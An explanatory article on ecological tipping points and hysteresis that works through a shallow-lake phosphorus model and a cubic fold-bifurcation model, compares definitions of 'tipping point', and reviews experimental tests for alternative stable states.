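# Tipping points and hysteresis: why undoing a change may not undo its effects

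## Stable states, feedbacks and attractors

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on past as well as present conditions. Such a system can change abruptly when an outside condition passes a critical value, and then stay changed after the condition returns to its earlier value. Scientists have proposed that lakes, coral reefs, forests, ice sheets and the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean can show hysteresis.

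Shallow lakes are the textbook example. Fertiliser runs off farmland into a clear lake with plants growing on its bed, and for years the water looks much the same. Once nutrients pass a certain level, the lake turns green with algae and the plants disappear. Cutting the inflow to its old level does not bring them back. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater vegetation in the late 1960s and early 1970s and regained it only in the 1990s, after a gradual reduction in phosphorus. According to *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001), clear water generally returns to such lakes at nutrient levels substantially lower than those at which the plants collapsed.

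### State variables, control variables and equilibria

A state variable is a quantity that describes the system, such as the phosphorus dissolved in a lake or the mass of algae. A control variable is an outside condition that someone sets or that changes independently of the system, such as the yearly inflow of fertiliser.

Modellers treat quantities that respond quickly to the rest of the system as state variables, and those that respond very slowly or not at all as parameters, called control variables here in the discussion of lakes (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003, *Alternative stable states in ecology*). In their fishery example, fishing pressure is a control variable if the fleet takes fish at the same rate whatever the size of the stock, but part of the state if boats stay in port when fish are scarce. Only relative speed matters. The loss of the Sahara's vegetation some 5,000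 years ago may have taken a century, but Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, call it fast because the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it was so much slower. They also warn against treating every non-living condition as external, since soil moisture that plants help to retain is part of the system.

An equilibrium is a state at which the system stops changing as long as the control variable stays fixed. A small model of a lake shows what this means in numbers. In the version that Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, analyse, the phosphorus concentration x changes at the rate

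dx/dt = c − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

where c is the inflow, −x is the loss of phosphorus through outflow and burial, and the last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles. The recycling is slight at low concentrations and climbs steeply near x = 1. All quantities are in scaled units.

When the inflow is 0.53, the rate of change is zero at three phosphorus concentrations: 0.537, 0.971 and 1.491. A lake that starts at 0.8 loses phosphorus faster than it gains it, by about 0.13, so the concentration falls towards 0.537. A lake that starts at 1.1 gains phosphorus faster than it loses it, by about 0.11, so the concentration rises towards 1.491. A lake at exactly 0.971 would stay there, but the smallest departure would grow until the concentration reached one of the other two values.

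At an inflow of 0.53, the system has two stable equilibria, 0.537 and 1.491, and returns to either one after a small disturbance from it. After a small disturbance from the unstable equilibrium at 0.971, it moves further away. A clear lake and a green one can therefore exist side by side under the same conditions, and ecologists call two such states alternative stable states.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. The simplest kind is a stable equilibrium. Some attractors are cycles, as when predator and prey populations rise and fall in turn. Others are chaotic, meaning the system fluctuates irregularly within the same set of states without ever repeating itself. An attractor's basin of attraction is all the starting points from which the system ends up at that attractor. In the model lake, concentrations below 0.971 are in the basin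 of the clear state, and those above it are in the basin of the green state.

Real ecosystems are never as constant as these equations suggest. Seasons and weather change population sizes, and many populations would probably fluctuate even in constant weather. Scheffer and Carpenter therefore prefer "regime" or "attractor" to "stable state", though most papers, including one by Scheffer and colleagues two years earlier, use the older phrase for clarity.

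### Why positive feedback is necessary and not enough

In a negative feedback, a change in the system causes a change in the opposite direction. The model lake's loss term is a negative feedback because the lake loses phosphorus faster when the water holds more of it. Without recycling, this is the only feedback left, and the equation becomes dx/dt = c − x, which has a single equilibrium at x = c. The lake returns to this equilibrium after any disturbance to its phosphorus level.

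In a positive feedback, a change in the system causes more change in the same direction, whether the change is good or bad. More phosphorus in the lake leads to more recycling, which adds more phosphorus. In a sparse animal population, individuals may have trouble finding mates, so a fall in numbers lowers the birth rate, which reduces numbers further.

A system with one state variable needs positive feedback to have two stable states. Between those states there must be a threshold, with the system moving up from just above it and down from just below. At the threshold, a small rise leads to a further rise, which is positive feedback. If every feedback were negative, the rate of change would fall steadily as the variable increased and could pass through zero only once, so there could be at most one equilibrium.

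In systems with several state variables, positive feedback can arise from a loop of negative effects. If two species suppress each other, an increase in species A reduces species B, which allows A to increase further. When individuals of both species compete more strongly with the other species than with their own, one species excludes the other, and which one survives depends on their starting numbers.

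The feedback must also be strong enough. For models of the lake type, Scheffer and colleagues give the condition that, at some value of x, recycling must rise faster with x than losses do. In the equation above, one extra unit of phosphorus always raises the loss rate by 1, and at the steepest point it raises the recycling rate by about 2.03, so the condition holds. With an exponent of 2 instead of 8, the steepest rise in recycling is only about 0.65, so the condition fails. The feedback still exists, and at some inflows it nearly triples the lake's response to a little extra fertiliser. But the lake has only one equilibrium at every inflow, so it returns along the same path when the inflow is reduced.

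Even a strong positive feedback produces two stable states only within a certain range of conditions. In the original lake, with exponent 8, only the clear state exists at an inflow of 0.3, and only the green state at 0.7. Finding a positive feedback in the field is therefore a reason to look for alternative stable states, but it does not show that they exist.

### The ball in the landscape

Textbooks usually picture these dynamics as a ball on a surface of hills and valleys. The ball's horizontal position is the state of the system. Valley floors are stable equilibria, hilltops are unstable ones, and each valley is a basin of attraction. The picture is exact for a system with one state variable, because one can compute a height for every state so that the downhill slope equals the rate of change. For the lake at inflow 0.53, Nolting and Abbott find a height of 0 at the green state, 0.011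 at the clear state and 0.047 at the hilltop between them.

The picture is misleading because the ball in the diagram has no momentum. Unlike a real ball, it cannot roll through a valley and up the far side. Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer (2020), in *Climbing Escher's stairs*, compare it to a marble in a very viscous fluid.

The more serious problem is that most systems with two or more state variables have no exact landscape. Let x change at the rate f(x, y) and y at the rate g(x, y). A surface whose slopes reproduce both rates exists only if the effect of y on f equals the effect of x on g at every point (∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x). A predator and its prey fail this test, because more prey speeds up the predator's growth while more predators slow the prey's. Such a surface also cannot represent a cycle, because the ball would have to roll downhill all the way round and end up where it started.

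Mathematicians have devised substitutes for a true landscape. The best known, the quasi-potential, is based on how likely random disturbances are to move the system from one state to another. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that ecosystems usually lack a true landscape, and use the quasi-potential instead. Attractors and basins exist whether or not anyone can draw a surface, so the valleys in a diagram of a reef or a forest are best read as an illustration of basins, not as something ecologists have measured.

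Ecologists also disagree about what makes one stable state more secure than another. Nolting and Abbott cite a catalogue of 163 definitions of "stability" in ecology. The two main properties are how fast the system returns after a small disturbance and how large a disturbance it can take without leaving its basin of attraction. Both have been called "resilience", but Scheffer and colleagues use the word for the size of the basin, which is the sense relevant to tipping.

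A state can recover faster from small disturbances and still be easier to leave. In the model lake, small disturbances die away faster in the clear state (at a rate of 0.899) than in the green state (0.797), so the clear state is more stable by that measure. But the climb out of the clear valley is smaller, at 0.036 compared with 0.047 for the green one. When Nolting and Abbott added random variation to the inflow, the simulated lake moved back and forth between the two states and spent more of its time green.

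### Two ways to change state

A disturbance can push a system out of its state and across the boundary of its basin even when the underlying conditions stay the same. If a flood washes a pulse of phosphorus into the model lake and raises the concentration from 0.537 to 1.0, the concentration keeps rising to 1.491 even after the inflow returns to its usual 0.53.

A system can also leave its state when changing conditions eliminate its basin. At an inflow of 0.7 the clear state no longer exists, and the lake turns green without any push. A fold bifurcation is the value at which a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish. Bringing the inflow back to 0.53 makes the clear state possible again, but the lake is now at about 1.68, above the dividing point of 0.971, so it settles at the green equilibrium.

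In practice the two work together. The first row of the table lists the equilibria that Nolting and Abbott report, and the other rows come from solving the same equation at higher inflows.

| Inflow | Clear state | Unstable equilibrium | Smallest push out of the clear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.537 | 0.971 | 0.434 |
| 0.60 | 0.622 | 0.899 | 0.277 |
| 0.64 | 0.688 | 0.843 | 0.155 |
| 0.70 | none | none | none needed |

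From the first row to the third, the clear lake's phosphorus concentration rises by little more than a quarter, while the push needed to tip the lake shrinks by almost two thirds. Someone who measured only phosphorus would see the rise from 0.54 to 0.69 but not that a modest flood could now send it to 1.6. Scheffer and colleagues argue that people tend to blame such shifts on the flood, hurricane or disease outbreak and overlook the slow change that had already shrunk the basin. They therefore advise managers to focus on land use and nutrient stocks, which change slowly enough to monitor and alter, whereas floods and hurricanes are hard to predict or prevent.

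### Where the idea came from

Beisner and colleagues trace the two routes to two traditions. Community ecologists, beginning with Richard Lewontin in 1969, took the environment as fixed and asked how many stable combinations of species it could hold, so in their version the ball moves across a fixed landscape. Ecosystem ecologists asked what happens when the environment changes, which moves the landscape under the ball. Much of the apparent disagreement depends on whether a modeller treats a quantity such as fishing pressure as part of the state or as an outside condition.

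In the founding paper, *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) objected to ecologists' habit of studying populations only near equilibrium, where the mathematics is easy. Holling defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist. By these definitions, the Canadian forests inhabited by the spruce budworm were very unstable but very resilient. The insect had broken out six times since the early 1700s, each time destroying most of the mature balsam fir and then becoming rare again, and these swings kept the community of fir, spruce, birch and budworm going.

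Holling's main evidence for separate basins came from the North American Great Lakes. Before 1930, fleets heavily fished the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time and then fell sharply, and the fish did not return when fishing eased. In Lake Michigan, the trout catch held at around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. The trout then collapsed to near extinction by the 1950s, after the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, had arrived through a canal. Holling argued that decades of harvesting had already reduced the trout's resilience, and that something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey had not arrived.

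This evidence is only suggestive, because the lakes were changing in several ways at once and nobody had an unfished lake for comparison. Holling conceded that worsening water quality might be keeping some of the populations low, though the herring had declined in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution.

For years afterwards, ecologists found it easier to produce alternative stable states in models than in nature. Noy-Meir (1975) applied predator-prey theory to pastures, treating livestock as the predator and grass as the prey. In 1977 the theoretical ecologist Robert May published a review of thresholds and breakpoints that extended the reasoning to insect pests and human parasites. Beisner and colleagues take this review as a starting point of the ecosystem tradition. Critics strongly disputed the first experimental examples. Interest revived around 2001, when Scheffer and colleagues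 reviewed cases from lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. They cautioned that a large shift can occur in a system with only one stable state, and that the strongest examples combine repeated shifts, a known feedback and a model that fits the data.

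## The fold bifurcation and the hysteresis loop

The model lake turned green when its inflow rose and stayed green when the inflow fell back. An equation with only three terms is enough to produce this behaviour, and it is simple enough that anyone can work out its thresholds by hand:

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + m

The state variable is x and the control variable is m. Both scales are arbitrary and have zero in the middle, so a negative x does not mean a negative amount of anything. The term 3x is a positive feedback that pushes x away from zero, faster the further away it is. The term −x³ is a negative feedback that is weak near zero but stronger than the positive feedback once x is more than 1.73 from zero.

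Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, use this equation for the slower of two linked systems and call cubic equations a widely used minimal model of tipping. No lake or ice sheet follows the equation exactly, so it cannot give the threshold of any real system, but it does show how a system can have different thresholds for collapse and recovery.

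### Finding the folds

At equilibrium dx/dt is zero, so m = x³ − 3x. Solving this for x is awkward, but one can choose values of x and compute m for each. Barfuss (2025) plots the equilibria of a closely related equation this way in *Tipping elements*, a set of course notes from the University of Bonn. With m on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, the points form a stretched S. The curve runs right from the bottom left to m = 2, x = −1, doubles back up and to the left to m = −2, x = 1, and then turns right again.

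The curve m = x³ − 3x turns where its slope, 3x² − 3, is zero. This happens at x = −1, where m = 2, and at x = 1, where m = −2. These two turning points are the folds. The system has three equilibria for any m between −2 and 2, and one for any m outside that range.

A small displacement from an equilibrium changes at a rate of 3 − 3x² per unit of displacement. This rate is negative where x is below −1 or above 1, so the displacement shrinks and the equilibrium is stable. Between −1 and 1 the rate is positive, so the displacement grows. The lower and upper arms of the S are therefore the alternative stable states, and the middle arm is the boundary between their basins of attraction. At m = 1, the stable states are −1.53 and 1.88, and the boundary is at −0.35.

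The system never settles on the middle arm, so that arm has to be found algebraically rather than by simulating until the system settles. Barfuss simulated the related equation at 501 values of the control variable from two different starting points, and the resulting plot has two stable arms with nothing between them.

### Around the loop

Suppose m is 0 and the system rests at the lower state, x = −1.73. Someone raises m in small steps and waits for x to settle after each one. At m = 1, x has risen to −1.53, and at m = 1.9 to −1.18. At m = 2 it reaches −1, where the lower arm ends. The slightest further increase in m leaves only one equilibrium, close to x = 2, and the system moves there.

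Raising m from 0 to 2 shifts x by 0.73, while the jump shifts it by 3. The jump starts slowly. At m = 2.1, x moves at a speed of 0.1 as it passes −1 and 4.1 as it passes 1.

Then the same person lowers m again. At m = 1.9 the lower state exists again, but the system stays on the upper arm, which is also stable there. When m is back at its starting value of 0, x is +1.73. The system stays on the upper arm until m reaches −2, where that arm ends at x = 1, and then x falls to about −2. Raising m back to 0 returns x to −1.73.

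| m | x while m is rising | x while m is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| −1.9 | −1.99 | 1.18 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.99 |
| 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The collapse threshold is the value of the control variable at which the system leaves its original state, here m = 2. The recovery threshold is the value at which it returns, here m = −2. Scheffer and colleagues call the departure the forward shift and the return the backward shift. "Collapse" is only a label in this model, since x = 2 is no worse than x = −1.

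Some definitions of hysteresis are broader than others. Barfuss counts any dependence on past states. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, use the term only when the tipping point in one direction differs from the tipping point in the other. *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a review for the British government, also counts a slow return as a form of hysteresis. In the cubic model, if m changes quickly, x lags behind it and traces a loop even where there is only one equilibrium. That loop shrinks to nothing as m changes more slowly, whereas the loop between the folds remains however slowly m changes. Barfuss reduced the lag by running the simulated system for 100 steps at each of 101 parameter values.

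### The loop as a landscape

The cubic model has one state variable, so it has an exact landscape:

V = −1.5x² + 0.25x⁴ − mx

The slope of V is −3x + x³ − m, which is dx/dt with the sign reversed. At m = 0, V has two valleys, at x = −1.73 and x = +1.73, both 2.25 below the hilltop at x = 0.

The term −mx tilts the surface. As m rises, the right-hand side sinks and the left-hand valley becomes shallower. At m = 1 the climb out of the left valley is 0.78, compared with 4.23 for the right valley. At m = 1.9 the climb out of the left valley is only 0.02. At m = 2 that valley has become a level shelf at x = −1, and past 2 the ball rolls off it to the right. When m returns to 0, the left valley is back, but the ball remains in the right one because a hill of height 2.25 separates them.

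### How the loop disappears

The number 3 in the equation sets the strength of the positive feedback. Replace it by a parameter a:

dx/dt = ax − x³ + m

The equilibria now satisfy m = x³ − ax. The curve turns where 3x² = a, that is, at x = ±√(a/3). Substituting these values gives folds at

m = ±2(a/3)^1.5

With a = 3, the formula puts the folds at m = ±2, as before. Barfuss's simulations correspond to a = 1, where the formula gives ±0.385, and the simulated system switches at control values close to ±0.4. Doubling the feedback from 3 to 6 moves the folds out to ±5.66, which makes the loop almost three times as wide. At a = 0.5 the folds are 0.27 apart, and at a = 0 they meet at m = 0 and vanish. For any negative a, the slope 3x² − a is positive everywhere, so x rises steadily with m and the system has a single equilibrium at each value of m.

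On a chart with axes m and a, the combinations that allow two stable states fill a wedge. Its edges are the two folds, and its sharp tip, called a cusp, is at a = 0, m = 0.

The wedge matters because in practice both a and m can change. A system with a = 3 and m = 1 can rest in its lower state indefinitely. If the feedback weakens until a falls below 1.89, that state disappears and the system jumps, even though m has not changed. Rocha and colleagues therefore argue that people should think of tipping lines or surfaces, made up of all the critical combinations of drivers, instead of a single point.

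Temporarily weakening the feedback can also make a system recover. If a stays at 3, a system in the upper state recovers only when m falls below −2. But if m is held at −0.1 and the feedback is weakened until a is below about 0.4, the upper state vanishes and the system drops to the lower one. It stays there when a returns to 3. In this model, then, temporarily weakening the feedback lets the system recover with m only about a twentieth as far below zero.

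Physicists use different terms for the same geometry. They call a change that jumps or shows hysteresis a first-order transition, and a continuous change a second-order transition. Rocha and colleagues warn that the word "critical" can cause confusion, because ecologists call a jump with possible hysteresis a "critical transition", while physicists reserve "critical" for continuous transitions.

### Four kinds of response

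The cubic model can produce four responses to a change in conditions that is later undone.

When a is well below zero, the response is smooth and reversible. At a = −3, moving m from −0.1 to 0.1 moves x from −0.03 to 0.03, and moving m back returns x along the same path.

Near a = 0, the response is steep but still reversible. The same change in m now moves x from −0.46 to 0.46, fourteen times as far. Lowering m back to −0.1 returns x to −0.46, but someone who saw only the increase could easily mistake it for the passing of a fold.

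When a is positive, the system shows hysteresis if m crosses a fold. At a = 3, a swing in m from −0.1 to 0.1 barely changes the system's state, because the folds are far away, at m = ±2. A swing from 0 to 2.1 and back moves the system to the other state, where it stays until m falls below −2.

A change is irreversible over a given period if no reversal of the control variable that is achievable in that period undoes it. This happens when the recovery threshold lies outside the range that m can reach. If a = 3 in the same equation and m cannot fall below −1, a system that passes m = 2 will never return, even though its curve is identical to that of a system that can. Such limits are common. The amount of fertiliser added to a lake, for example, cannot fall below zero. Time can also be the limit. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), an Amazon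 rainforest that had become savanna-like would have no viable way to recover for several centuries, even if temperatures fell to today's level.

Whether a response is irreversible therefore depends on how far people can change the control variable as well as on the shape of the curve. Shifting the whole S-shaped curve along the horizontal axis can make a recoverable system unrecoverable, even if the curve keeps the same shape.

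Scheffer and colleagues draw the smooth, steep and folded curves side by side and note that related ecosystems can follow different curves. Shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis as nutrients change, while deeper lakes may respond smoothly. In the cubic model, these lakes would have different values of a.

Rocha and colleagues find the division into linear, reversible and irreversible changes useful for teaching but too rigid for real systems. A system that has always changed smoothly may develop hysteresis under a new climate, and the reverse can happen too. The class can also depend on how much detail a modeller includes. Simple models of disease spread give continuous outcomes, but dividing the population into groups or networks can introduce hysteresis. Added detail can have the opposite effect in models of forest turning into savanna, where the change is abrupt if the modeller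 treats the landscape as a single point but can become smooth if it spreads across space.

### Why the two jumps need not match

The loop of the cubic model is symmetric. The folds are equally far from zero, and x jumps by 3 at each. This is because replacing x by −x and m by −m leaves the equation unchanged, so every event as m rises has a mirror image as m falls.

Adding an x² term to the cubic equation leaves the two jumps with the same size and course, as long as the control variable m acts as an added constant. Sinet and colleagues show that a change of scale turns any cubic equation at one of its folds into dx/dt = 3x − x³ + 2, and the constant term, where m enters, does not affect how much the scales change. Unequal jumps require a different kind of equation, such as the one for the model lake. The lake turns green at an inflow of 0.66, where phosphorus jumps by 0.87, and clears at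 an inflow of 0.39, where phosphorus drops by 0.81.

Real systems need not be symmetric, because different processes usually maintain the two states. For example, grazing animals keep a grassland open by eating tree seedlings. An established woodland persists because the animals cannot destroy adult trees and the shade suppresses the grass that would carry fires.

Bärtschi and Petchey (2024), in *Reflecting on the symmetry of ecosystem tipping points*, tested how much such differences matter. In their model, cyanobacteria produce oxygen, which inhibits sulfur bacteria, and the sulfur bacteria produce sulfide, which inhibits the cyanobacteria. In the first version, both groups grow, die and are inhibited at the same rates. They made it easier for oxygen to enter and harder for sulfide to enter in small steps, simulating a million hours at each, and then reversed the sequence. The system switched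 between an oxygen-rich and an oxygen-free state, and the jumps in the two directions were equal.

They then broke the symmetry, in some runs by changing how strongly oxygen inhibits the sulfur bacteria, and in others by letting the supply of one chemical vary over a wider or narrower range than the supply of the other. Both changes made the jumps unequal, and the inequality grew in proportion to the imbalance.

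To get the symmetric version, Bärtschi and Petchey had to remove one of the three groups of microbes from an earlier, more realistic model in which the jumps already differed. They warn that their model is too abstract to apply directly to restoration. Still, it gives a reason not to use a collapse to predict the recovery that follows. An observed collapse shows the position of one fold and the size of one jump, but ecologists need to observe a recovery or have a well-tested model to learn the other fold and jump.

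### What counts as a tipping point

In the broadest sense, a tipping point is a critical value beyond which a system moves to a qualitatively different state. Authors disagree about whether the move must also be abrupt, hard to undo, or both.

Scheffer and colleagues call a transition "catastrophic" when conditions pass a fold. Such a transition is always abrupt relative to the change in conditions and always comes with hysteresis. Hastings and colleagues start from a much wider definition, in which a tipping point is any state where a small change in parameters can significantly change the system's properties. They treat abruptness and irreversibility as extra requirements that authors often add. They also count seven mechanisms of tipping, including the fold. Some of the others, such as tipping by noise, need no critical value of the control variable.

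The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point in its Sixth Assessment Report as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" means that the change need not be abrupt or irreversible. In the IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary*, a change is abrupt if it is substantially faster than the changes typical of the system's history.

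The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) include the draft proceedings of a November 2025 workshop in Paris, where scientists criticised this wording as vague and confusing. They proposed defining the tipping element or system instead of the point. Under their definition, crossing a critical threshold must set off self-reinforcing changes that are "abrupt and/or not reversible on human timescales". This drops the word "often", so the changes must have at least one of the two qualities. The scientists also proposed calling a change abrupt when the response speeds up out of proportion to its cause, regardless of how the system behaved in the past. These are the participants' views, not IPCC policy.

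The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, gives stricter definitions of a tipping point. One requires rapid change and a system that cannot return to its former state. Another, credited to the IPCC in 2019, says the change is often abrupt and the system does not return even if its drivers ease. The international report *Global Tipping Points* (2023) requires change that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, with impacts that are "frequently abrupt and often irreversible".

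| Definition | Must the change be abrupt? | Must it be hard or impossible to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheffer and colleagues, catastrophic transition | yes | yes, through hysteresis |
| Hastings and colleagues, general definition | no | no |
| IPCC, Sixth Assessment Report | no | no |
| IPCC workshop proposal, 2025 | only if it is reversible | only if it is not abrupt |
| IPBES assessments | yes | yes |
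| Wording of 2019 listed by IPBES | no | yes |
| Global Tipping Points | no, but it must be self-perpetuating | no |

The British overshoot review draws on two assessments that show why the two qualities need separate treatment. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) count ice sheets as having tipping points even though the ice responds more slowly than the warming that causes the loss. Wang and colleagues (2023) classify the loss of Arctic winter sea ice as tipping but reversible. IPBES's rule, which requires rapid and permanent change, would exclude both cases. The broad sense avoids this problem by treating reversal as a separate question.

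Passing a fold does not immediately make a change self-perpetuating. Suppose m rises from 0 to 2.1 and x starts to climb. If m drops back to 0 while x is still at −0.5, x returns to −1.73, because at m = 0 the boundary between the basins is at x = 0. If m drops back after x has passed 0, x continues to +1.73. Rocha and colleagues note that mathematicians use "tipping point" for the critical value of the control variable and "threshold" for the boundary between basins, though most people use the words interchangeably. The collapse and recovery thresholds are both values of m.

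The meaning of "irreversible" varies as much as that of "tipping point". For example, after m has risen past 2 and returned to 0, the cubic system sits at x = +1.73. This change is irreversible in the usage that Hastings and colleagues describe, because undoing the change in m did not undo the change in x. It is also irreversible for Wang and colleagues, who use the word when a return takes centuries or needs a reversal much larger than the original push. In the IPCC's usage, a change is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that, so the answer here depends on when, if ever, m will naturally fall below −2. A manager who can push m to −2.1 within ten years would reasonably call the same change reversible over a decade. The Paris participants noted that irreversibility is clearer when a time scale is given, and asked for a definition of "human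 timescales", a term their own proposal does not define.

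## Telling hysteresis from slow recovery and permanent loss

A lake that stays green for years after its nutrient inflow returns to normal may have two stable states, but there are other explanations. It may be recovering slowly towards its only stable state. Something else about the lake may have changed in the meantime, or a species that kept the water clear may have died out. The green state may also be a long transient, which looks stable for years and then ends on its own. A manager needs to know whether the lake is recovering slowly or is in a second stable state, because waiting works only in the first case.

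### How a lag imitates a loop

Consider a slow system that has one stable state at every value of its control variable k:

dx/dt = (k − x)/T

The state x always moves towards k. If k stays fixed, 37% of any gap between them remains after a time T, and 5% after 3T.

If T is 10 years and k rises from 0 to 10 at a rate r of 0.1 a year, x hardly moves at first. The gap between them widens until x rises as fast as k, which happens when (k − x)/T = r. From then on x stays rT, or 1, below k. When k then falls at the same rate, x is soon 1 above it. At k = 5, x is 4 on the way up and 6 on the way down, a difference of 2rT. When k gets back to 0, x is still at 1.

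On a graph of x against k, these paths form a loop, and you cannot tell from its shape that the system has only one stable state. When r is 0.01 a year, the gap is 0.2. It closes completely as r approaches zero, while the cubic model's loop stays open. A faster ramp makes the cubic loop somewhat wider, because m keeps changing while x is still crossing from one arm to the other.

| Rate of change of the control variable | Width of the loop, lag with T = 10 | Width of the loop, cubic model |
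|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | about 4.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | about 4.15 |
| approaching zero | 0 | 4 |

A loop recorded at a single speed is therefore weak evidence of hysteresis. Real systems can have both a lag and two folds, so we have to compare loops recorded at different speeds to tell how much of the width would remain if conditions changed very slowly.

### Other reasons a system stays changed

Restoring one condition does not restore a system if another has changed. In a lake with no phosphorus recycling, the phosphorus concentration x follows dx/dt = c − sx, where c is the inflow and s is the rate at which water and sediment carry phosphorus away. With s = 1 and c = 0.53, the concentration settles at 0.53. Suppose the inflow rises for some years and then returns to 0.53, but a new dam has meanwhile halved s. The concentration now settles at 1.06. Waiting longer or reducing the inflow more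 slowly would not change this, but the lake has only one stable state, and removing the dam would return the concentration to 0.53. Soils that still leak old fertiliser can have a similar effect by keeping the inflow high.

The second condition is often climate. In *Ecosystem Recovery to Historical Targets Becomes Unattainable Under Modelled Fishing and Climate* (2025), a modelling study of the Barents Sea, sensitive groups such as plankton-eating fish cannot recover to historical targets under severe climate change. Some apparent changes of state are also part of a slow cycle. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (2005), Schröder, Persson and De Roos point out that longer records show a regular cycle lasting decades in the North Pacific, where ecologists often cite abrupt shifts as examples of alternative stable states.

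Extinction differs from ordinary hysteresis, which has a recovery threshold even if it is out of reach, because extinction removes part of the system. In the standard equation for the growth of a population N, dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K), growth is zero when N is zero, whatever the values of the growth rate g and the carrying capacity K. A species that is gone everywhere therefore has no temperature threshold at which it would recover.

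A species that has disappeared from only one place is a harder case, because its absence may or may not be a stable state. In the equation above it is not, since a few arriving individuals would start to multiply. Beisner and colleagues call a community with a species missing a "boundary state" and describe a new species' arrival as a move off the boundary. Schröder and colleagues accept such a community as stable only if something stops the species from returning, such as an Allee effect, in which a population grows poorly or shrinks when it is sparse. Researchers can test for this by releasing some individuals. If a small group dies out and a large group persists under the same conditions, the place has two stable states.

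A long transient can look like a stable state or a failed recovery. In the cubic model at m = 2.001, the lower state no longer exists, but x moves at a speed of only 0.001 as it passes −1. The crossing takes about 57 time units, compared with about 6 at m = 2.1. Hastings and colleagues call the remnant of the vanished state a "ghost". An observer who watched for 20 units would probably record a stable state. Similarly, if a manager lowers m to −2.001, just past the recovery threshold, the system lingers near x = 1 for about as long, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the reversal had failed.

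Transients can also occur because organisms live a long time. When the ecologist Robert Paine removed starfish from stretches of rocky shore, the mussels there grew too large for starfish to eat. These mussels survived after the starfish returned, so the shore still looked different. But the starfish ate the young mussels, and none replaced the old ones as they died. Schröder and colleagues therefore classify this as a transient.

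### Tests that separate the causes

An experimenter can hold conditions fixed and wait, start the system from different states under the same conditions, or reverse the change more slowly. Hysteresis, slow recovery and permanent loss each give a different pattern of results across these tests.

| Cause | Hold conditions fixed and wait | Start from different states | Reverse more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
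| Slow recovery | recovers | all reach the same state | gap shrinks to zero |
| Long transient | moves after a long delay | all reach the same state eventually | transient has time to end |
| Another condition changed | stays changed | all reach the same changed state | gap remains |
| Species lost | stays changed | outcome depends on whether the species is present | gap remains |
| Two stable states | stays changed | outcome depends on the starting state | gap narrows but does not close |

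Waiting longer or reversing the change more slowly can show whether a system is just recovering slowly. To distinguish a second stable state from a change in some other condition or the loss of a species, researchers need to start the system from different states and, where a species is missing, reintroduce it.

In a reversal experiment, Schröder and colleagues require the control variable to change much more slowly than the system responds. The variable must also go past each threshold, because the system does not move at the threshold itself. The same experimental unit must undergo the change in both directions, because separate units, each held at a different value, cannot reveal a jump that depends on history.

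Failing to find two stable states is evidence against them only under the conditions tested. Someone who tested the model lake only at an inflow of 0.3, below its recovery threshold, would see it recover from any pulse of phosphorus and miss the hysteresis loop.

### Standards of proof in ecology

In 1983 the ecologists Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa set out the evidence needed to show that a community has alternative stable states. The contrasting communities must occur in the same environment, and each must persist at least until every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. The disturbance that switches the community should also resemble a natural one.

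Charles Peterson objected in 1984 that a strict demand for identical environments could rule out genuine cases. Mussels and seaweeds change the rock they live on, so two established communities will have different surroundings even if they began on the same bare surface. Peterson instead asked for experiments showing that the same site could hold either community. Schröder and colleagues take a middle course, requiring identical external conditions and, where organisms alter their habitat, further experiments to separate cause from effect.

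Of 35 experiments judged by these standards, 13 demonstrated alternative stable states, 8 showed there were none, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, conclusively showed different thresholds for change in the two directions. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments did.

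Laboratory and field results may differ for two reasons. Laboratory communities are artificial and live in constant conditions, which may create alternative states that storms and seasons would prevent outdoors. Field experiments may also be more likely to miss alternative states that exist. Schröder and colleagues doubt that the length of the experiments explains the difference, because the two settings had similar numbers of conclusive tests. But 10 of the 19 field experiments failed to qualify as tests, compared with 4 of the 16 in the laboratory.

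The turnover rule is the main obstacle in field studies. One turnover takes hours or days for bacteria but two centuries for trees with 200-year lifespans. Coral reefs are among the hardest cases because they change slowly and are often interrupted by storms or other disturbances, as Mumby, Steneck and Hastings (2013) argue in *Evidence for and against the existence of alternate attractors on coral reefs*. The rule is also too lenient in some cases, because a middle stage of succession can replace itself for several generations before giving way to the next.

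Ecologists who cannot run such tests use indirect evidence, such as abrupt changes over time or sharp boundaries between neighbouring communities. Scheffer and Carpenter treat field observations as hints and call for experiments and models as well. Schröder and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system has alternative states. That is a reasonable rule for a scientific claim, but a lack of proof does not show that a forest has only one stable state, since almost nobody could have run the experiment.

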